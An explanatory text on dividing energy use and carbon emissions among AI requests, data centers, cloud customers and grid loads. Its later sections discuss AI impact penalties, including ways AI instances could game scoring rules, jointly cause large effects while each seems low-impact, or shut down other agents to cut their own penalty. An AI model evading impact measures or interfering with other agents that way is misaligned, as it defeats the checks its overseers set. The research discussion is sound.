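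Lu warns that the token rule can assign too much energy to long answers when batching makes better use of the machine. In the example, it instead assigns C 200 joules less than the averaging rule does, because C runs alone for most of its time. But many serving systems fill a place in the batch as soon as an answer is finished. If two other requests always run alongside C, each step uses 6 joules and produces three tokens, so C's fair share is 2 joules per token, or 800 joules in all. An operator who still used the old rate of 3 joules per token would assign it 1,200. Estimating an agent's energy from a fixed figure per token can lead to the same mistake, because the figure ignores how full the batches were.

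Marginal energy can also be unstable at low load. Request A adds 400 joules if it is alone on the server but only 100 if any other request is running for the same 100 steps. In a batch of 30, adding or removing one other request makes no such difference, at least until the batch is full and the operator has to start another machine.

The default rule also leaves out the idle energy. If the server in the example would have used 600 joules over the same seconds without any requests, its meter shows 2,400 joules, but the rule assigns only 1,800. An operator who wants the footprints to add up to the metered total has to divide the remaining 600 joules by some other rule.

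Lu's data allow a rough estimate of marginal energy on real chips. In a statistical fit to benchmark measurements, energy per answer is almost exactly proportional to the number of output tokens, which supports the token rule as an average. Energy per answer also falls as the batch grows, in proportion to b^−0.536, where b is the batch size. The energy of the whole batch is then proportional to b × b^−0.536 = b^0.464, so 1 percent more requests add about 0.46 percent more energy, and the marginal footprint would be a little under half the average. This estimate is only suggestive, because the fit compares different models and machines and doesn't track one server as requests arrive.

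### Hardware and training

The emissions from making hardware, usually called embodied emissions, need a rule that spreads them over time. An operator might divide a server's embodied emissions by its expected life in hours and assign each job a share for the hours it uses. This works for an inventory but can mislead someone choosing where to run a job.

Suppose a job needs 1 kWh on an old server or 0.8 kWh on a new one, and the electricity emits 400 g/kWh. If both servers already exist, choosing the old one adds 80 g to actual emissions. But the old server can appear better once embodied emissions are included. If the operator has assigned most of the old server's embodied emissions to earlier jobs, this job's share might be 20 g there and 150 g on the new server, giving totals of 420 g and 470 g. Noman Bashir and co-authors object to this reasoning, which they call the sunk-carbon fallacy,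 according to *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2026). Embodied emissions do belong in a decision about whether to buy the new server.

Training presents the same difficulty, but the lifetime is less certain. If training a model emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2e and the model processes 100 trillion tokens before the developer retires it, each token's share is 0.0001 g and a 500-token answer's share is 0.05 g. If the model processes only 10 trillion tokens, the same answer's share is 0.5 g. Nobody knows the right figure until the model is retired, and developers of leading models don't publish token totals.

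*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposal from the carbon-software company Watershed, includes training emissions in the footprint. For a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, training makes up between 32 and 56 percent of the footprint, depending on the assumed number of tokens over the model's lifetime. Including training makes sense if the aim is to divide all of AI's emissions among its users. Canceling one request would not reduce training emissions, although losing many customers might persuade a developer to train less.

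### How cloud providers divide the total

Schneider and Mattia (2024), in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud*, describe how Google assigns data center electricity to its own products. They separate idle power, which a machine draws when it is on but doing no work, from dynamic power, which is everything above that. Where several users share machines, they assign each user idle power in proportion to the resources reserved for it and dynamic power in proportion to its processor use. They reason that Google installs machines because users want capacity available, and that the machines draw extra power because users run jobs.

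Their example is a data center with two users. One has reserved all the capacity for high-priority jobs, and the other runs low-priority jobs in whatever capacity the first isn't using. Idle power is a constant 6 megawatts (MW).

| | Total power | First user's share of use | Charged to first user | Charged to second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 14 MW | 75% | 6 + 6 = 12 MW | 2 MW |
| Night | 12 MW | 50% | 6 + 3 = 9 MW | 3 MW |

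At night, both users do the same amount of work, but the first is assigned a footprint three times as large. This seems fair, because the second user's jobs have to wait whenever the first needs the machines, and Google would need just as many machines without those jobs. The method is attributional, since the shares add up to the metered total, but it also approximates the marginal figures that matter to each user. The low-priority user's share is roughly what its jobs add in the short run, while the share of the user who reserves capacity also includes the machines that the reservation keeps running.

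The separation matters because idle power accounts for about 60 percent of a server's average energy use, according to Schneider and Mattia. If one task keeps a server 40 percent busy and an identical task joins it, power rises by only about 30 percent. If the server draws 100 units of power with the first task, it draws 130 with both, an average of 65 per task. The second task adds only 30, which is again a little under half the average.

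Outside customers usually get a cruder figure. Wiesner and colleagues surveyed 50 cloud providers in September 2026 and compared the methods of eleven that give customers carbon reports for general computing. Amazon allocates the emissions of its main computing service by hours of use, adjusted for machine size. Google divides each product's energy among the items on its price list, then allocates it by use. In many of these systems, a customer who leaves a rented machine idle gets the same footprint as one who runs it at full load. Renting a smaller machine usually lowers the reported figure, but moving work to hours with cleaner electricity does not under any of the documented methods. None of the ten specialist providers of AI chips in the survey gave customers individual emissions figures.

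An engineer who makes a program more efficient may therefore see no change in the company's official footprint. Wiesner and colleagues propose linking the engineer's estimate to the provider's report through a residual, which is the reported total minus the estimates for all the customer's programs. Suppose the provider reports 100 kg of CO2e for a month, while the customer estimates 45 kg for a chat service and 15 kg for an overnight job. The residual is 40 kg. If 10 kg of it varies with energy use, the customer splits that part 3 to 1, in proportion to the estimates. The other 30 kg comes from idle capacity and hardware, and the customer splits it in proportion to the capacity each program requires, here 4 to 1.

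| | Estimate | Energy-driven residual | Capacity-driven residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | 45 kg | 7.5 kg | 24 kg | 76.5 kg |
| Overnight job | 15 kg | 2.5 kg | 6 kg | 23.5 kg |
| Sum | 60 kg | 10 kg | 30 kg | 100 kg |

The footprints now add up to the reported total, and the chat service's footprint includes the spare capacity its busy hours require. But any set of estimates would add up this way, because any error in them goes into the residual. If the engineer cuts the chat service's estimate by 10 kg and the provider still reports 100 kg, the residual grows to 50 kg. Wiesner and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives depend on whether the provider's total changes in response, and think today's reports are too coarse for the method to work well. They want providers to publish more detailed figures.

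### Totals for whole data centers

Guidi and colleagues estimated that 403 very large US data centers used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, and they attributed 37 to 54 million tonnes of CO2 to that electricity. They divided each region's data center demand among its power plants in proportion to how much each plant generated in a year. This is an average method, which they call attributional.

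Their carbon total, like their earlier figure for PJM, may be too high even as an average. The central estimate of 82 TWh and 45 million tonnes implies about 545 g/kWh, but at the same typical rates for gas and coal, the fuel mix they report for all 403 data centers would emit about 305 g/kWh, or 25 million tonnes. In one passage, the researchers call the PJM figure a "combustion" intensity, so they may have divided emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants alone. Their figure of 440 g/kWh for Oregon suggests the same, since dams supply much of that state's electricity.

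If so, the result is neither a proper average nor a marginal estimate, although it may be closer to the short-run margin. Guidi and colleagues themselves recommend consequential methods for deciding when or where to operate a new data center.

Most of the 403 data centers' electricity must have gone to something other than short chat answers, such as ordinary cloud computing, training and longer AI tasks. OpenAI reported about a billion ChatGPT messages a day in late 2024. Bahi calculates that at 0.34 Wh each, these would draw an average of 14 MW, while the data centers averaged over 9,000 MW.

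### The quarrel over video streaming

A similar dispute arose over video streaming. Around 2019, news outlets reported that half an hour of Netflix emitted 1.6 kg of CO2, a figure from the Shift Project, a French think tank. George Kamiya of the International Energy Agency disputed this in a 2020 article for Carbon Brief, whose updated version put the figure at about 18 g, nearly 90 times lower. The Shift Project had confused bits with bytes, which made its figure eight times too high, and it corrected the estimate to 0.2 kg that year. Much of the remaining gap arose because it assumed that networks and data centers use more energy per gigabyte than Kamiya did.

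Both sides of such disputes commonly multiplied the amount of data by the energy used per gigabyte, which is very uncertain. A 2014 review by Vlad Coroama and Lorenz Hilty found published values for the internet ranging from 0.0064 to 136 kWh per gigabyte. The values differed partly because researchers included different equipment and studied different years. Energy per gigabyte also falls quickly as the same equipment carries more traffic.

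A correct value would still mislead someone deciding whether to lower the picture quality, because network equipment draws nearly the same power whether it is busy or not. Suppose a household's share of the network draws a constant 10 watts, plus 0.02 watts for every megabit per second of traffic. The constant part uses 7.3 kWh over a month. If the household downloads 300 gigabytes in that month, the average is 0.024 kWh per gigabyte.

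| One hour of video | Data | Network energy by the average | Energy added by the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High definition, 5 megabits per second | 2.25 GB | 55 Wh | 0.1 Wh |
| Ultra-high definition, 15 megabits per second | 6.75 GB | 164 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

Switching to the lower quality saves 0.2 Wh of network energy, not the roughly 110 Wh calculated from the average. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet warned against estimating savings from the average in the journal Joule in 2021. The usual correction is to model the constant power separately, allocate it to users by connection or by time, and add a small amount for the traffic.

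Traffic still matters in the long run, because network companies build enough capacity for the busiest hours. Wiesner and colleagues cite a method by Daniel Schien and co-authors that assigns more of the fixed energy to traffic at peak times. Under this method, streaming a film at nine in the evening has a larger footprint than streaming the same film at four in the morning.

Lu's standard for AI requests uses the older method to calculate the carbon of sending a request to a distant data center, multiplying the data sent by an energy value of between 0.006 and 0.60 kWh per gigabyte. Delivery makes up 0.25 percent of the footprint of a short text request but 66 percent for requests that send large documents. The emissions assigned to delivering a large document may be a reasonable share of the network's total, but if network power barely changes with traffic, most of them would remain if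 the user never sent the document.

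## Why can many negligible effects add up to a large one?

In the server example, removing one of the thousand AI instances saves 10 watts, while removing fifty or all of them saves 20 watts per instance. Hardly anyone would notice the effect of one instance, but all thousand together draw 20,000 watts, about as much as sixteen average American homes.

Part of the large effect is the sum of the small ones, since a thousand effects of 10 watts make 10,000 watts. The rest is the servers' fixed power draw, which the small effects don't include. "Without this instance, the servers would draw 10 watts less" is true of each instance, but only while the other 999 are running. Adding up a thousand such statements therefore doesn't give the difference between a full data center and an empty one.

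The result depends on the decision unit, meaning what is varied to measure an effect: one act, one instance, or the policy that all copies of a model follow. Suppose each of the thousand instances habitually starts a helper instance, so that 2,000 instances run on 40 servers and draw 40,000 watts. If one instance does without its helper, the saving is 10 watts. If the developer makes the same change to every copy, 20 servers shut down and the saving is 20,000 watts, or 20 watts per helper. Ekvall describes the extreme case, in which someone can close a whole system and the consequential figure equals the average.

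### When is a change too large for marginal data?

An analyst needs a rule for when to stop treating a change as small. The *ILCD Handbook* (2010), a guide to life-cycle assessment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives one. A decision counts as large if the extra demand it causes in a year exceeds either the production capacity that companies replace in a year or 5 percent of total capacity, whichever is lower.

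The handbook's example is a material with a worldwide capacity of 10 million tonnes a year, made in plants that last 25 years. Companies replace 4 percent of the plants each year, so the limit is 400,000 tonnes. Any decision that adds more demand than this should lead to new plants beyond the normal replacements. If the plants lasted ten years, companies would replace 10 percent a year, but the 5 percent cap would keep the limit at 500,000 tonnes.

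The analyst uses average data for the existing supply when a decision is below the limit, and switches to long-run marginal data above it, but only for the processes where capacity changes.

The test covers "the analysed decision alone", in the words of the *ILCD Handbook*. Suppose a hundred manufacturers each decide to use 10,000 more tonnes of the material a year. Each decision amounts to 0.1 percent of capacity, so all hundred assessments use data for existing plants. Together the manufacturers need a million more tonnes, two and a half times the limit, and the new plants that supply them appear in none of the assessments. If a government ordered the same hundred manufacturers to make the same switch, its assessment would have to include the new plants. (The reasoning about thresholds in the flight example avoids this gap by giving each manufacturer a small chance of triggering a new plant.)

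Something like this happened with glycerine, a by-product of making biodiesel from vegetable oil. At first, each tonne from a biodiesel refinery replaced a tonne from a glycerine plant, so analysts could credit biodiesel with the avoided emissions. No single refinery was likely to change the glycerine industry, but by the time the handbook came out, biodiesel glycerine had forced nearly all the world's glycerine plants to close. Another tonne then had almost no production left to replace and might even be waste. The handbook therefore warns against using a credit from 1990 to assess a policy that would make a fifth of US diesel from crops.

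Ekvall, Azapagic and colleagues (2016), in *Attributional and consequential LCA in the ILCD Handbook*, found the guidance inconsistent, both internally and with much earlier research, and recommended revising it. The internal problem is easy to see. The handbook's general principle is that a study supporting a decision should reflect the consequences of that decision as well as possible, yet for small decisions it prescribes attributional modeling. It also reverses the usual order of the data:

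| Size of the change | Usual consequential practice | *ILCD Handbook* |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Marginal data | Average data |
| A large part of the system | Incremental data | Long-run marginal data |
| The whole system | Average data | Long-run marginal data |

The 5 percent rule is still useful as a rough warning that a decision may lead to new construction. But it isn't a good test of whether a marginal figure is accurate, because the figure can be wrong for much smaller changes. In the server example, adding one instance to a thousand is a change of 0.1 percent, but it adds 510 watts instead of 10.

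### Data centers that follow one signal

Electricity has many such steps, because each power plant can increase its output only so far before another has to take over. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, used a model of the 682 fossil-fuel units on PJM's grid to calculate the effect of large changes in a data center's demand. At nine in the morning on January 20, 2025, the marginal unit burned coal and emitted 960 g/kWh, but it had only 47.5 MW to spare. A data center that needed 100 MW more would have used up that capacity and taken the other 52.5 MW from a gas unit at 400 g/kWh. The whole increase would have averaged about 660 g/kWh, so the marginal factor overstated its emissions by 45 percent.

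Shi and Yan treat the 100 MW as one data center, but ten data centers that each added 10 MW would have the same joint effect. Each operator could correctly calculate that its data center alone would add 9.6 tonnes of CO2 in an hour. The ten figures add up to 96 tonnes, but the data centers together would add only about 66.

The error can also go the other way. Jiang, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?*, describe a small market with 48 MW of demand and three power plants:

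| Plant, cheapest first | Capacity | Output at 48 MW of demand | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 MW | 25 MW | 1,000 g/kWh |
| Second | 20 MW | 20 MW | 600 g/kWh |
| Third | 10 MW | 3 MW | 200 g/kWh |

In the model, consumers who care about carbon reduce demand by 16 MW. The first 3 MW come off the cleanest plant, because it is also the most expensive, and the remaining 13 MW come off the second. If sixteen consumers each cut 1 MW and calculated the effect of acting alone, each would report a saving of 0.2 tonnes an hour, or 3.2 tonnes in total. From the plant data, the real saving is 3 × 0.2 + 13 × 0.6 = 8.4 tonnes an hour. The sum of the individual effects can therefore be larger or smaller than the joint effect, depending on which plants reduce output next.

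How often this matters depends on the size of the change. Shi and Yan calculated how often the marginal factor was wrong by more than 10 percent in 2025:

| Increase in demand | Share of hours in a month with an error above 10% |
|---|---|
| 50 MW | 7–12% |
| 100 MW | 15–21% |
| 1,000 MW | 60–83% (42% in July) |

A thousand megawatts is less than 1 percent of PJM's generating capacity, far below the handbook's limit. Their model leaves out transmission limits, so it can't reproduce the real marginal unit in every hour, but any grid with both coal and gas plants will have steps like these. They also cite a study of a German grid model in which, in most cases, the marginal factor was exact only for changes of about 5 MW.

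Large errors for one data center don't necessarily mean large errors over a year. In *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025), Cote and Sun simulated three or eight data centers in the western United States that could shift up to 20 percent of their load. The actual change in emissions was close to 90 percent of what marginal factors predicted. Shi and Yan point out that such totals can be accurate even when most hourly estimates aren't, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. This cancellation helps when estimating a scheduling program's yearly effect, but not much when choosing the best hour on a given night. *Using Geographic Load Shifting to Reduce Carbon Emissions* (2022) reports that small shifts were quite effective, while larger ones made the predictions less accurate and tended to save less carbon.

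The errors are less likely to cancel if all the data centers react to the same signal. Lin and Chien (2023), in *Adapting Datacenter Capacity for Greener Datacenters and Grid*, simulated data centers on a reduced model of California's grid. Their main scenario has thirty data centers, each able to vary its demand between 80 and 200 MW, for a combined range of 3,600 MW. On one simulated spring day, they all followed the grid's average carbon intensity, cutting demand at four in the morning and raising it at two in the afternoon. There was not enough clean power in the afternoon for all of them, so fossil-fuel plants had to start. Total emissions rose by the equivalent of 8 percent of the data centers' daily emissions, although any one of them could probably have shifted its demand in the same way without harm.

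The average signal caused part of the problem, but a marginal signal could also mislead the data centers if it stayed fixed while all thirty acted on it. When they instead planned a day ahead and shared their plans with the grid operator, their emissions fell by about 12 percent, compared with 3 to 5 percent when each acted separately.

Besides sharing plans, another solution is a signal that changes as people respond to it. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) simulates 100 German households whose electric cars charge when power is cheap. With a fixed price forecast, they all charge in the same cheap hours and create a new peak. If the wholesale price rises with demand from cars across the country, the new peak almost disappears. This works when electric cars are spread evenly. If one street had far more than its share, the national price would presumably rise too little to protect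 the local cables.

*COAST* (Feng, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a crowding penalty to each possible start time for a computing job. The penalty is based on the square of the number of processor cores in use, so it is higher at busy times. A job that needs 10 cores adds 10² = 100 to the total in an empty time slot, but 110² − 100² = 2,100 when other jobs are already using 100 cores. The program considers one job at a time and moves it only if the job's combined penalty for carbon, waiting and crowding falls. Every move also lowers one overall sum, so the process must eventually stop, though not necessarily at the best possible schedule.

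In simulations, this method reduced the peak load by 23.8 percent compared with sending every job to its cleanest slot, and kept 93 percent of the carbon savings. Each job's crowding penalty is still marginal, but the program recalculates it after the other jobs move. But Feng and colleagues leave the carbon intensity of each slot fixed, so the method doesn't account for the jobs' joint effect on power plants.

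### An AI with a penalty for changing the world

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making AI systems measure their own effects in a similar way. They are mainly worried that a powerful AI with a simple goal, such as filtering spam, might change the world drastically to achieve it (by shutting down the internet, for example). Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest giving the AI an objective of the form

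U = u − μR.

Here u is the reward for doing the task, R is an impact penalty that grows with the AI's effect on the world, and μ is the weight of the penalty. The reward u has an upper limit so that no success at the task can make up for a very large R.

R is a consequential measure because its baseline is the world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. To keep that world a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

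Any action moves atoms around, so the measure has to ignore trivial differences. One proposal is to choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity use because it would immediately reveal whether the AI was on. They would allow the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share "is likely to be lost in the noise".

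This is sensible for one AI but not for many, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a county's electricity demand varies randomly around its usual level with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and R depends only on whether demand is above that level. The probability that it is above is initially 50 percent. One more instance on a busy server adds 10 watts, which raises that probability by 0.00004 percentage points. A million instances on 20,000 servers add 20 MW, which raises it to about 98 percent.

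| | R | Penalty if μ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, with the others running | 0.0000004 | 0.0004 |
| A single AI that draws all 20 MW | 0.48 | 480 |

If a task is worth at most 1, a single AI that needed 20 MW would not run. A million separate instances would all run, because each subtracts only 0.0004 from the value of its task. If the designers also rounded tiny changes down to zero, the instances would have no penalty.

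Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs may have a large impact through their individual decisions, even if none of them does so alone. Five years later, the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that existing work was about the side effects of single agents, and it lists systems of several agents as an open question.

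Much of the research has instead been about the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three options:

| Baseline | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The world as it was when the agent started | The agent has a reason to stop changes that other people make |
| The world in which the agent never acted | The agent has a reason to undo its earlier effects, even if people now rely on them |
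| The world in which the agent does nothing from now on | Doing nothing can itself be harmful, as when a self-driving car is in a bend |

The first baseline resembles a company's comparison of this year's emissions with last year's, where the difference also includes changes the company did not cause. The other two baselines remove one agent's actions and leave the other agents in place, so each of the thousand instances would again have a measured effect of only 10 watts.

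Even for one AI, the decision unit can be too narrow. Some impact penalties are based on how much an agent increases its own ability to achieve various goals. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent could avoid such a penalty by creating a second agent, whose abilities don't count as the first agent's. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline should account for the second agent, which wouldn't exist if nobody had switched on the first. But that baseline doesn't help when a company starts a thousand instances independently of each other.

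### Measuring each AI as if it were alone

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest addressing the joint impact by making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others. They mention this only briefly and call it a patch for one problem, not a proof that no others remain. They explain a similar indifference in more detail in a thought experiment about an asteroid.

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if aimed correctly. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the planet is a very large impact. So the designers use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice provides the horizontal coordinate and Bob provides the vertical one. Each AI's objective counts only the worlds in which the other is off. With Bob off, the laser misses whatever Alice does, so she can give the correct coordinate and still have a low impact under her objective. The same is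 true of Bob. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

Armstrong and Levinstein do not apply the remedy to shared resources, so applying it to the servers is an extrapolation. If indifference means the same thing as in the asteroid example, each instance measures its effect as if no other instance were running. It therefore counts itself as adding 510 watts to an empty data center. The penalties for a thousand instances would be based on a total of 510,000 watts, more than 25 times the 20,000 watts that they actually use. An instance might refuse a task that was worth much more than the electricity it really required.

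On another reading, each instance treats the others' behavior as fixed, even if it may influence them. The measured effect is then still 10 watts, so the remedy doesn't change the result.

Both readings also fail when harm begins only above a threshold. Suppose the data center has a circuit breaker that cuts the power if the servers draw more than 25,000 watts. With 1,300 instances, they draw 26,000 watts and the breaker trips. One instance alone draws 510 watts and causes no outage. Removing one of the 1,300 leaves 25,990 watts, so the outage happens anyway. The penalty for the outage is therefore zero for every instance on either reading. With 1,251 instances, by contrast, the servers draw 25,510 watts, and removing any one of them lets the operator shut down a server and brings the total to exactly 25,000. Measured with the others present, all 1,251 instances now get the full penalty for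 the same outage. (Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed degrees of responsibility for outcomes like this that several agents cause jointly.)

| Case | Sum of effects, each measured alone | Sum of effects, each measured with the others present | Actual joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 instances | 510,000 W | 10,000 W | 20,000 W |
| 1,300 instances and the breaker | 0 outages | 0 outages | 1 outage |
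| 1,251 instances and the breaker | 0 outages | 1,251 outages | 1 outage |
| Alice and Bob | 0 asteroids deflected | 2 asteroids deflected | 1 asteroid deflected |

Adding up the impacts of AIs measured one at a time overstates their joint impact when they share a fixed burden, because each measurement includes the whole burden. The sum understates the joint impact when an effect needs several AIs at once. The asteroid example depends on this understatement, which lets two AIs, each with a measured impact of zero, save the planet together. So Armstrong and Levinstein propose indifference both to get a large joint impact and to prevent one, and they do not discuss the tension.

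The remedy may still be useful against deliberate cooperation. If an AI's objective ignores every world in which other AIs are running, the AI gains nothing by leaving half of a harmful plan for another AI to finish. But the thousand instances together draw 20,000 watts without cooperating, because a thousand people happen to want answers at the same time. Making the instances indifferent to each other does not change that.

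Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the asteroid scheme fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were off while observing that it was on, and their behavior would probably become undefined. Instances in a data center are in a similar position if they can see how busy the servers are or exchange messages.

A developer has a better option than indifference, because a penalty used in training affects every copy of the model. The developer is choosing a policy for all the copies, so the relevant comparison is between a world in which they all follow it and one in which none do. That comparison includes the full 20,000 watts and the outage, but it does not determine how much of either belongs in a single instance's score.

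## How should AI instances be scored for their use of shared resources?

The thousand AI instances in the server example draw 20,000 watts together. Their operator might want to turn that total into a score for each instance, either to train the model or to bill the instance's owner. There are at least five reasonable rules:

- The marginal score is the power that the servers would save without this instance, if the other 999 carried on as before.
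- The equal share is the total divided by the number of instances.
- The proportional share divides the total in proportion to the power that each instance itself adds.
- The joint-effect share is the power that the servers would save without any copies of the model, divided by the number of copies.
- A limit with marginal charges caps the total, for example at 25,000 watts, and charges each instance its marginal score within the cap.

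### Five scores for the same change

Suppose one instance doubles its power use from 10 to 20 watts, perhaps by checking its answers more often. The total rises by 10 watts, to 20,010. If all thousand instances do the same, the total rises to 30,000 watts.

| Score of one instance | Before | It alone doubles | All thousand double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | 10 W | 20 W | 20 W |
| Equal share | 20 W | 20.01 W | 30 W |
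| Proportional share | 20 W | 39.98 W | 30 W |
| Joint-effect share | 20 W | 20.01 W | 30 W |
| Limit with marginal charges | 10 W | 20 W | Over the limit |

When one instance doubles its use, total power rises by 10 watts, and only the marginal score rises by the same amount. The equal share rises by 0.01 watts, because the increase is divided among all 1,000 instances. The proportional share rises by 19.98 watts, to 20/10,010 × 20,010 = 39.98 watts. About half of that rise is fixed power that the servers were already drawing, which moves from the other instances' scores to this one.

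When all the instances double together, every score rises by 10 watts. A developer who only compares scores from before and after an update to the whole model would therefore see no difference between the rules.

The joint-effect share matches the equal share in the table because all thousand instances are copies of one model. If only 75 of them were copies of one model, removing those 75 would save 1,250 watts, as calculated earlier, so each copy would score 16.7 watts. With 25 copies, each would score 10 watts, the same as the marginal score.

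### Choices by one instance and by every copy

A good score leads an instance to use more power only when the work is worth it. Suppose the value of work is also measured in watts, so that a job worth 5 watts justifies using up to 5 watts of power. Extra checking that uses 10 watts and is worth 5 is then a waste. But if total power use is split equally among a thousand instances, the checking adds only 0.01 watts to the instance's own score, so the instance does it. If all thousand do this, each score rises by 10 watts for work worth 5. This is the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gets the whole benefit of using more but bears only a small part of the resulting harm.

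The proportional share has the opposite fault. Checking that is worth 15 watts and uses 10 should be done, but it would raise the instance's score by 19.98, so the instance skips it. The marginal score leads to the right choice in both cases.

A marginal score can still lead to the wrong choice about whether to run at all. Suppose all thousand instances are doing background jobs worth 15 watts each. An instance that stops alone saves 10 watts, so judged by its marginal score, it should keep running. If they all stop, they save 20 watts each, which is more than the jobs are worth. A developer who controls every copy should stop them all, and any of the three kinds of share would show this.

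| Rule, if all instances are copies of one model | Scores sum to the total | Right about one instance's extra use | Right about a policy for all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | No, to half of it | Yes | Only if no server starts or stops |
| Equal share | Yes | No, far too lenient | Yes |
| Proportional share | Yes | No, too strict | Yes |
| Joint-effect share | Yes | No, far too lenient | Yes |
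| Limit with marginal charges | No, but the operator checks the total directly | Yes | Prevents an excessive total, but not waste below the limit |

A mixed rule does better than the plain shares. The operator can score each instance on its own power plus an equal share of the fixed 10,000 watts. Averaging over orders of arrival gives the same scores. If an instance doubles its power, its score rises by 10 watts, from 20 to 30, and the scores still sum to the total of 20,010. But an instance deciding whether to run would still be scored at 20 watts, though running would add only 10.

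Under a limit of 25,000 watts, only 500 of the thousand instances can double their power. The operator can raise the price per watt until demand falls to the limit. If the value of the extra checking ranges evenly from 0 to 10 cents an hour across the instances, then at a charge of 5 cents an hour the checking is worth the charge for about 500 of them.

The limit also prevents the outage from the previous section, in which 1,300 instances tripped the circuit breaker but each had a marginal score of zero for the outage. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) measures how much better the outcome would have been if an individual or group had acted as well as possible while the others acted the same. By this measure, any 50 of the 1,300 instances could have prevented the outage. That is more sensible than a score of zero, but it doesn't help the operator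 choose which 50 to blame. A limit avoids that choice because the operator turns away the 1,251st instance.

### Baselines and gaming

The rules need different baselines, and users can game each of them.

| Rule | Baseline | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | The servers without this instance | Spread a harmful plan over so many instances that removing one changes nothing |
| Equal share | None | Merge ten instances into one that does all their work |
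| Proportional share | None | Move work to equipment that the meter doesn't cover |
| Joint-effect share | The servers without this model | Present one model as many different models |
| Limit with marginal charges | None for the limit, the servers without this instance for the charges | Reserve power early, whether or not the work needs it |

Merging ten instances into one lowers their combined equal share from 200 watts to about 20, although the work still takes as much power. Under the joint-effect rule, a developer can instead halve every instance's score, from 20 watts to 10, by passing off the thousand copies as forty models with 25 copies each.

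The joint-effect rule also has the most uncertain baseline. If the model did not exist, some of its users would run a rival's model on the same servers. If half of them did, and the rival used as much power per instance, the servers would still draw 10,000 watts. The joint effect would then be 10,000 watts instead of 20,000.

### Clinginess

An agent that is penalized for all agents' combined resource use can reduce its penalty by interfering with other agents. AI safety researchers call this clinginess, and impact penalties that use the world's starting state as their baseline have the same problem.

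On the servers, an instance scored on the whole 20,000 watts can cut that total by 10 watts if it stops its own work, or by 1,000 if it shuts down fifty other instances. Scoring it on an equal share gives it less reason to interfere with the others. Shutting down fifty of them leaves its share at 19,000/950 = 20 watts, but slowing all the others to 5 watts each would reduce its share to about 15.

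Whether a marginal score avoids the problem depends on what the operator holds fixed. If the operator compares the actual total with the total had the instance done nothing, shutting down fifty others still counts as a saving of 1,000 watts. If the operator assumes the others would behave the same either way, the shutdown earns no credit. But then the score also leaves out any extra work the instance persuades fifty others to start. Designers of impact penalties have faced the same trade-off between an incentive to control others and an incentive to act through them.

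Including the value of everyone's work in the score helps. If each of the fifty jobs is worth 30 watts, shutting them down saves 1,000 watts but loses work worth 1,500 watts. The operator can also deny instances permission to stop one another, but an instance needs no special permission to persuade others to stop.

### Difference rewards

Marginal scores are common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error from rewards. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the usual form, the difference reward:

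D = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with this agent's replaced by a default).

G is the global reward, which measures how well the whole system does. Any action that raises D also raises G, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does. For the servers, G could be minus the total power in watts. If the default action is to be switched off, D is −10 for a normal instance and −20 for one that has doubled its power. If the default is to run at 10 watts, D is 0 and −10. Doubling power lowers D by 10 in both cases, so both defaults give the instance the right incentive, but the level of its score depends on which default somebody chose.

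The designer could instead give every agent the global reward, since it too changes by the correct 10 watts. But if each of the other 999 instances uses 20 watts a tenth of the time and 10 watts otherwise, their total use varies with a standard deviation of about 95 watts, and an instance can hardly detect its own 10. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* argues more generally that both rewards agree with the goal of the whole system, but agents in a large system learn far more easily from the marginal one.

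Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with 168 simulated agents, each of which chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors produces total enjoyment proportional to y × e^(−y/6), which is highest with six visitors. A seventh visitor lowers the total from 2.21 to 2.18, so the marginal reward for coming is −0.03. An equal share of the total is 2.18/7 = 0.31, which makes coming look worthwhile.

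If all seven nights count equally, the best arrangement is six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which gives a total enjoyment of about 13.2, compared with 3.1 if the agents spread out evenly. On average over 50 runs, agents with the marginal reward reached the best outcome. Agents with the global reward did too, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. With equal division, total enjoyment was very low and fell further as the agents learned.

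A second experiment is closer to the case of AI copies, which tend to make the same choice in the same circumstances. Each leader had two followers that always picked the same night as the leader. Wolpert and colleagues gave each agent its own marginal reward and chose payoffs to cause as much trouble as possible. The agents did very badly, and the total got worse over time. The marginal reward compared the actual outcome with an impossible one, in which the leader stayed away and its followers came anyway.

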